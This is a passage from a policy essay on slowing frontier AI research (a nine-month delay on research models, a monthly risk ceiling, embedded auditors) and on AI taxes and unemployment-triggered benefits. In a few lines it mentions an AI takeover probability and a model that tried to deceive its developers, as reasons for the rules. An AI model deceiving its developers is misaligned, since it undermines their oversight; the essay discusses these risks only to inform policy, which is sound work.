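The same reader worried that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on whether the models behaved as intended. This is only partly right, because customers could use the new models for other work during the nine months and would find many faults. They would learn less about how a model behaves when helping to build another AI system, which is the use that matters most here. The group would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

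The rule also does not address other dangers. A company could still train and sell a model with the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra, and a larger training run could produce a sudden jump in capability even if its researchers used old tools. Nine months later, those researchers could use the new model too. The rule would delay the jump's effect on research, so somebody would have to use that time to check whether the model was safe.

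### A ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project's preferred system would limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work would cause an irreversible catastrophe over the coming period. The government would take a weighted average of these estimates and require the company to keep it below a maximum, such as a 1 percent existential risk per month.

That figure comes from an illustration in which the group supposes that a full-speed transition from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover. It also supposes the ceiling could reduce this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, the combined risk would be 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42 percent.

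However, a monthly ceiling allows more total risk the longer the transition lasts. If slower development stretched the transition to 30 months and the companies used their full allowance throughout, the total risk would rise to about 60 percent. The government would have to lower the monthly ceiling as development slowed, or limit the total as well.

This proposal is attractive because a company could comply in whatever way reduced risk most. It could choose a less efficient but safer design, monitor its models more closely, or withdraw one that had tried to deceive its developers. Restraints would also tighten as danger rose, even if the pace of progress stayed the same. Mowshowitz finds this the most interesting of the group's proposals, though harder to implement than the others.

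It is also the least automatic, because every period would need new judgements and companies would press the assessors for favourable ones. The group warns that a government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked, which is easy to imagine after the withdrawal of Fable 5. A compute share or a nine-month delay would apply to every frontier company in the same way.

### Auditors inside the companies

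All these rules depend on information that only the companies have, so the group would embed auditors, from the government or an independent organisation, with the same access as a trusted employee. To enforce the compute shares, the auditors would check that work a company described as serving customers really was for outside customers. To enforce the nine-month rule, they would read records of what newer models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. AI systems could do much of this reading, and the company could have their memories wiped afterwards to protect its secrets.

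METR has had employee-level access at Anthropic, but only with the company's consent. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post objected that a company could cooperate while an audit was harmless to it and withdraw access once the findings threatened its training. Another commenter replied that banking had solved this problem by giving examiners a legal right of entry.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features that are standard in more established industries. It proposes four levels of assurance, from audits over a limited period to continuous checks that could withstand deliberate deception. In September, Anthropic committed to independent evaluators, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). However, an auditor enforcing a brake would need access that the company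 could not revoke.

Legal access alone would not be enough, since Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had it and acted too late. Auditors would face fewer difficult judgements under the nine-month rule than under a risk ceiling, because they would need to establish a model's age and what it was doing rather than the probability of a catastrophe.

### The missing law

The AI Futures Project believes the US government could already require companies to slow down, with very little preparation. A critic replied in the comments that no existing law clearly allows this. The Supreme Court had ruled 6–3 that a president could not use emergency economic powers to impose peacetime tariffs, and the Defense Production Act exists mainly to increase factory production rather than to restrict data centres. The critic estimated that a new law and its regulations would take four to six years, which could be well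 after the Automated Coder milestone.

Others answered that Congress passed emergency laws within days after the September 11 attacks and during the pandemic, and that the government had already restrained AI companies in 2026 without a new law. The speed of those orders doesn't show that courts would uphold a standing rule. But the critic's estimate is a strong argument for drafting the law before a crisis, as another commenter recommended, because a stabiliser avoids delays only once it has been enacted.

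Hammond suggests a quicker route, in which companies would make an agreement under the Defense Production Act with narrow protection from antitrust law. An industry body could then organise outside testing and enforce coordinated delays. The agreement would bind only the companies that joined.

### Could the companies simply stop?

Critics accused the letter's signatories of seeking rules that would protect their employers from competition, and of asking Washington to halt work the industry could halt itself, according to The AI Daily Brief. Amodei responded to a similar charge in August by saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down the frontier companies (Fortune, 2026). The proposals for compute shares and older research models support that defence, because they would restrain the leaders and give smaller rivals a chance to catch up.

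The usual answer to the second complaint is that a company that stops alone merely falls behind. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* concludes that companies have to slow down together and need a way to check that the others are doing so. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disagrees, arguing in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that the situation is now so dangerous that nobody at a frontier company should be doing capabilities research, and that one company stopping would make it easier for others to follow. In August, Mowshowitz was not yet convinced, but he was much less confident than two weeks earlier.

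### A delay longer than the American lead

The first objection reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) was that China would have no reason to wait. China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Experts also doubted that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would agree on a slowdown when they met in September (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). The Institute for Progress makes a more modest recommendation, that the two countries use their talks on AI to write joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and prepare ways of verifying them.

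The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down alone could still be worthwhile for the United States. China might follow because it also wants to avoid disaster. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal, and American companies would have time to improve their security. The group estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much Chinese progress depends on American work. If China were close to overtaking the United States, the United States could speed up again.

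That last step would require a discretionary decision, and the nine-month rule might force it early. If Chinese models are only four to eight months behind, China's newest are already better than the nine-month-old American ones. American researchers would be working with tools one to five months behind those of their Chinese rivals, who might also be able to buy access to the latest American models. With a four-month delay, American researchers could use models at least as good as China's own, even at the low end of the group's estimate. But with capability doubling every three months, those models would be only about 40 percent as capable as the newest American ones.

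## An AI tax tied to wages, and benefits that expand with job losses

Several proposals from 2026 copy economic stabilisers more closely than any rule for AI research does. They respond to wages or unemployment, which statistical offices already measure and which can recover after a bad year. They are meant to protect workers' incomes rather than to prevent a catastrophe.

### A tax that can become a subsidy

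Automation affects wages in two opposite ways. When software takes over a task, companies need fewer people to do it. But cheaper production can also increase sales and so raise demand for people to do the remaining tasks. On balance, AI replaces labour if the first effect is larger and complements it if the second is larger.

In July 2026, Choi and Connell's *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* extended a leading macroeconomic model of automation to cover both AI that replaces labour and AI that complements it. In the model, an AI tax designed for the first case causes large welfare losses in the second, and a policy designed for the second also lowers welfare in the first. Choi and Connell propose a rule that taxes automation when real wages (wages adjusted for prices) fall and subsidises it when they rise. Of the policies they compared, only this rule raised welfare in both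 cases.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the best policy is a 20 percent tax if AI replaces labour and a 20 percent subsidy if it complements labour, and the welfare loss grows with the square of the distance from the best rate. The adaptive rule moves in the right direction but gets only halfway to the best rate.

| Policy | Gain over no policy if AI replaces labour | Gain over no policy if AI complements labour |
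|---|---|---|
| Fixed 20% tax | +4 | −12 |
| Fixed 20% subsidy | −12 | +4 |
| Adaptive rule | +3 | +3 |

With these numbers, a government would have to be more than 75 percent sure that AI replaces labour before a fixed tax was worth the risk. The adaptive rule doesn't depend on that forecast, but it does depend on measuring wages correctly. If it moved 10 points in the wrong direction, it would lose 5, so it would have to get the direction right more than 62.5 percent of the time to be better than doing nothing.

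Choi and Connell propose two reforms to put the rule into practice. The first would equalise taxes on labour and capital. Labour usually bears the higher rate, which gives companies a tax reason to replace workers with software. The second would be a national sales tax on AI use, whose rate could be negative. An independent labour-market body would index the rate to the unemployment that AI causes, or to the change in real wages.

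They argue that people who want faster AI and people who want slower AI should both commit to this rule in advance, because both sides expect the evidence to prove them right.

### Separating AI from everything else

A jump in oil prices lowers real wages, so a rule tied to real wages would tax AI for a shock it did not cause. Tying the rule to AI-induced unemployment instead would avoid this, but the independent body would have to estimate how many people would have jobs if AI did not exist.

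Comparing occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks with those in which it can do few would understate the damage, because people who lose jobs in the first group will look for work in the second and push down pay there. The evidence so far is also hard to interpret. In testimony to the US Senate, Palagashvili cites two studies that found signs of weaker job entry among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations, but neither found a broad rise in unemployment among exposed workers.

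Average wages can rise when AI eliminates jobs. Suppose five people earn $20 an hour and five earn $40. If AI eliminates two of the lower-paid jobs, the average for the eight people still working rises from $30 to $32.50. A rule tied to that average would subsidise AI while it was putting junior staff out of work. If the index counted the two unemployed people as earning nothing, the average would fall to $26 and the rule would impose a tax.

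The body would also have to choose whether to tie the tax to the change in wages or to their level. If wages fell from 100 to 80 and then rose to 84, a rule based on the latest change would start subsidising AI while workers still earned 16 percent less than before. A rule based on the level would keep the tax until wages returned to 100.

Delays in wage data cause another problem. Suppose the rule sets a 5 percent tax for each 1 percent fall in real wages over a quarter, and an equal subsidy for each 1 percent rise. Suppose also that wages fall for a year and then rise for a year.

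| Quarters | Change in real wages per quarter | Rate with immediate data | Rate with data two quarters late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | −1% | 5% tax | None |
| 3–4 | −1% | 5% tax | 5% tax |
| 5–6 | +1% | 5% subsidy | 5% tax |
| 7–8 | +1% | 5% subsidy | 5% subsidy |

The late rule has the wrong rate for half of the two years. If wages changed direction every two quarters, it would always have the wrong sign, which is the danger Friedman saw in long delays. The delay matters much less if AI pushes wages down steadily for a decade, because the rule misses only the first six months.

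The government could avoid the attribution problem by helping everyone who loses income, whatever the cause. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends this, along with preparing existing stabilisers such as unemployment insurance for any kind of shock. This works well for benefits, since a person who has lost a job needs money whether the cause was AI or a bank failure. But a tax meant to discourage AI helps only if AI caused the job losses, so the approach suits it less well.

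### A bill tied to the unemployment rate

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), a bill of this general kind introduced in the House of Representatives in August, would tax large AI companies and raise the rate automatically as unemployment rises.

A company would pay the larger of two amounts, one based on the market value of its tokens and the other on its revenue from AI services and some dealings with related companies. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports rates of 2 percent on tokens and 3 percent on revenue while unemployment is 5 percent or less. A company with $1 billion of AI revenue and tokens worth $1 billion would pay $30 million. If it sold tokens worth $2 billion for the same revenue, it would pay $40 million, so it could not escape the tax by charging less than market value.

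The bill's trigger is harder to dispute than an estimate of AI's effect on wages. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the bill uses U-4, an official unemployment rate that also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think there are no jobs for them. But U-4 rises in any recession. After a banking crisis, the bill would raise taxes on AI companies just as their customers were cutting back, whereas an ordinary stabiliser takes less from the economy in a slump.

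The spending side would offset some of this. According to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the revenue would pay for a new Work Protection Administration, which would create jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and care. The programme could grow as unemployment rose. But the tax would never become a subsidy, and would stay at its minimum rates even if AI were raising everyone's pay.

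The Treasury could also suspend or adjust the tax in extraordinary national emergencies. Mass unemployment might count as one, in which case an official could suspend the tax in the situation Congress wrote it for.

### When a subsidy should become a tax

*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) also concludes that the best policy can change from a subsidy to a tax, but for a different reason. Its model has cognitive workers, manual workers, traditional capital such as machines and buildings, and AI. The model assumes that more AI lowers cognitive wages relative to manual wages, while more traditional capital raises them.

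The government in the model wants to redistribute income but must keep people willing to work. If it taxes a well-paid group too heavily, members of that group can cut their hours, earn as little as the other group and receive the same treatment. As long as cognitive work pays better, AI weakens this incentive by lowering cognitive workers' hourly wages, so they must work more hours to match a manual worker's income. The government can then redistribute more, so the best policy subsidises AI and taxes traditional capital.

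Once AI has made manual work the better-paid kind of work, manual workers are the ones who might cut their hours. More AI raises their relative wage, which makes cutting hours easier, so the government should then tax AI and subsidise traditional capital. A universal basic income, paid equally to everyone, would not change either result.

Growiec and colleagues describe the turning point as the moment when cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs, although workers in the model cannot change type. They think AI could soon reach that point but do not specify a date or a wage for it.

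Their trigger can give a different result from Choi and Connell's. Suppose half of all workers do cognitive work for $40 an hour and half do manual work for $25, and AI changes those wages to $32 and $35. The average rises by 3 percent, so a rule tied to average wages would subsidise AI, while the other model would tax it. If AI instead cut both wages by a tenth, the average-wage rule would tax AI and the other model would go on subsidising it. Before choosing an index, a legislature therefore has to decide whether it cares more about the general level of pay or the gap between groups.

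Neither approach supports a permanent rate. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a model in which taxes on workers who benefit from AI support the workers it replaces. The best rates depend on how productive AI is, so they have to change as it improves.

### Taxing capability or taxing every token

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero proposes the tax on research compute and also suggests a separate tax on AI use, at a rate that rises with the model's capability. Calero assumes that weaker models mostly help workers and stronger ones mostly replace them. If so, a flat tax would discourage the helpful uses along with the harmful ones.

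Calero is not sure that the assumption is right and would use evidence of job losses to set the tax. If job losses followed capability, the tax would rise with capability. If they followed the total amount of AI use, the rate would be flat, and if AI caused no job losses, there would be no tax. This is more cautious than fixing the schedule now, but a government would have to make a discretionary choice between the schedules after the losses began.

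Calero acknowledges two other problems with the proposal. Nobody has a simple way to rank models by capability for tax purposes, and the compute used per question is a poor substitute. Companies could also avoid the tax by switching to open-weight models, which they can download and run themselves. If a task cost $1.00 on a commercial model and $1.30 on an equally good open one, any tax above 30 percent would drive customers to the open one. The House bill would tax companies that use open-weight models to reduce workforce costs, but a tax inspector would then have to establish why a company employed fewer people.

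A flat token tax is simpler than one tied to wages. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, define it as a surcharge on a model's use at the point of sale. At a 10 percent rate, the country where the customer used the model would collect 10 cents on each $1 of tokens. They recommend different rates for different model families because token counts depend on the model and the language.

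AI companies could under-report their tokens, so Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud providers check the figures. A provider would first try to verify the count from outside the model. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use. It would inspect the model's internal workings only as a last resort.

Like Korinek and Lockwood, they would tax only final consumers. That is sensible for raising revenue, but a company that replaced its accounts department with AI agents would not pay the tax. A tax meant to slow job losses would have to cover such business use. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) lists token taxes among the taxes on AI companies and their products, separately from the automation taxes that employers would pay.

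Token taxes would also do little to prevent catastrophe. Calero points out that the danger comes mainly from more capable models, not wider use of existing ones. A token tax would slow research only indirectly, by leaving companies with less revenue to invest in it.

### Benefits that start at a threshold

Stabilisers can also work through spending. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, published in April 2026, includes "adaptive safety nets", in which cash payments, training and wage insurance would expand when disruption from AI passed set thresholds. Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job. According to The Decoder, the extra help would end when conditions stabilised.

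That last condition could be met while millions more people were still out of work, because unemployment that rose from 4 to 9 percent and stayed there would be stable. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* similarly points out that the existing system's designers meant it to cover temporary losses of income, not a lasting change in the kinds of work available.

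Anthropic (2026) published a similar plan in June, with responses for unemployment of about 5 percent, about 10 percent, and above any historical peak. Anthropic would use the unemployment rate as the main trigger while watching wages and other signs. At the 10 percent level, it would also support regulations and incentives to manage how quickly companies replace workers, provided they applied to every company.

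The United States has had a benefit trigger since 1970, when Congress created a programme that extends unemployment insurance in states with high unemployment. Anthropic notes that the programme can start late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions as well. Many states also run the payments on old computer systems, which took months to put emergency extensions into effect during the pandemic, so benefits could be triggered on time and still reach people late.

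A more basic objection, which Mitchell raises in *YLH Analysis*, is that OpenAI's proposal does not specify who would define the measures or set the thresholds. Whoever did so could choose levels that the economy would almost never reach. US unemployment has reached 10 percent in only three downturns since 1948, so a programme that began at that level would have missed most recessions. The definition can matter as much as the threshold, because if the trigger counted only layoffs that employers blamed on AI, employers could keep the count low by giving another reason.

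A sloped rule would limit this kind of manipulation. Suppose a stepped rule gives unemployed people 26 extra weeks of benefits once unemployment reaches 8 percent, and none below that. A sloped rule might instead give six extra weeks for each percentage point above 5, or about 17 weeks at 7.9 percent. An official who quietly moved the starting point from 5 to 6 percent would reduce the extra weeks to about 11, but could not eliminate them.

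### What a safety rule could borrow

A public index would be useful in a safety rule. Statistical agencies publish wage and unemployment figures on a fixed schedule, and an AI company can't revise them. By contrast, OpenAI itself decided when GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level. An independent body could publish a capability index in the same way, but it would have to keep the test questions secret so developers could not train on them.

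Companies and sceptical legislators may also accept a strict rule more readily if it can loosen as well as tighten. The rule would need to be tied to a measure that can improve, such as the share of attacks that a developer's safeguards stop. The restriction could then ease as independent testers confirmed the improvement.

A safety brake triggered only after harm occurs, as the wage tax is, would not work, because an AI catastrophe that killed most people might leave nobody to adjust the brake. If the wage tax starts six months late, the government can use later revenue to compensate workers for lost income, and officials can use each year of data to correct the rate. Wages can recover too, although the harm is only partly reversible, since some people will have sold their homes or ended their careers.

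Officials can also learn much less about the risk of catastrophe from quiet years than they can about jobs from wage figures. Suppose the annual chance of catastrophe is either 2 percent or 0.1 percent, and officials think the two equally likely. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 82 percent in the first case and 99 percent in the second. After ten such years, officials should still put the chance that they face the higher risk at 45 percent, down from 50. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be a poor reason to relax a safety rule, even though rising wages can justify a lower AI tax.
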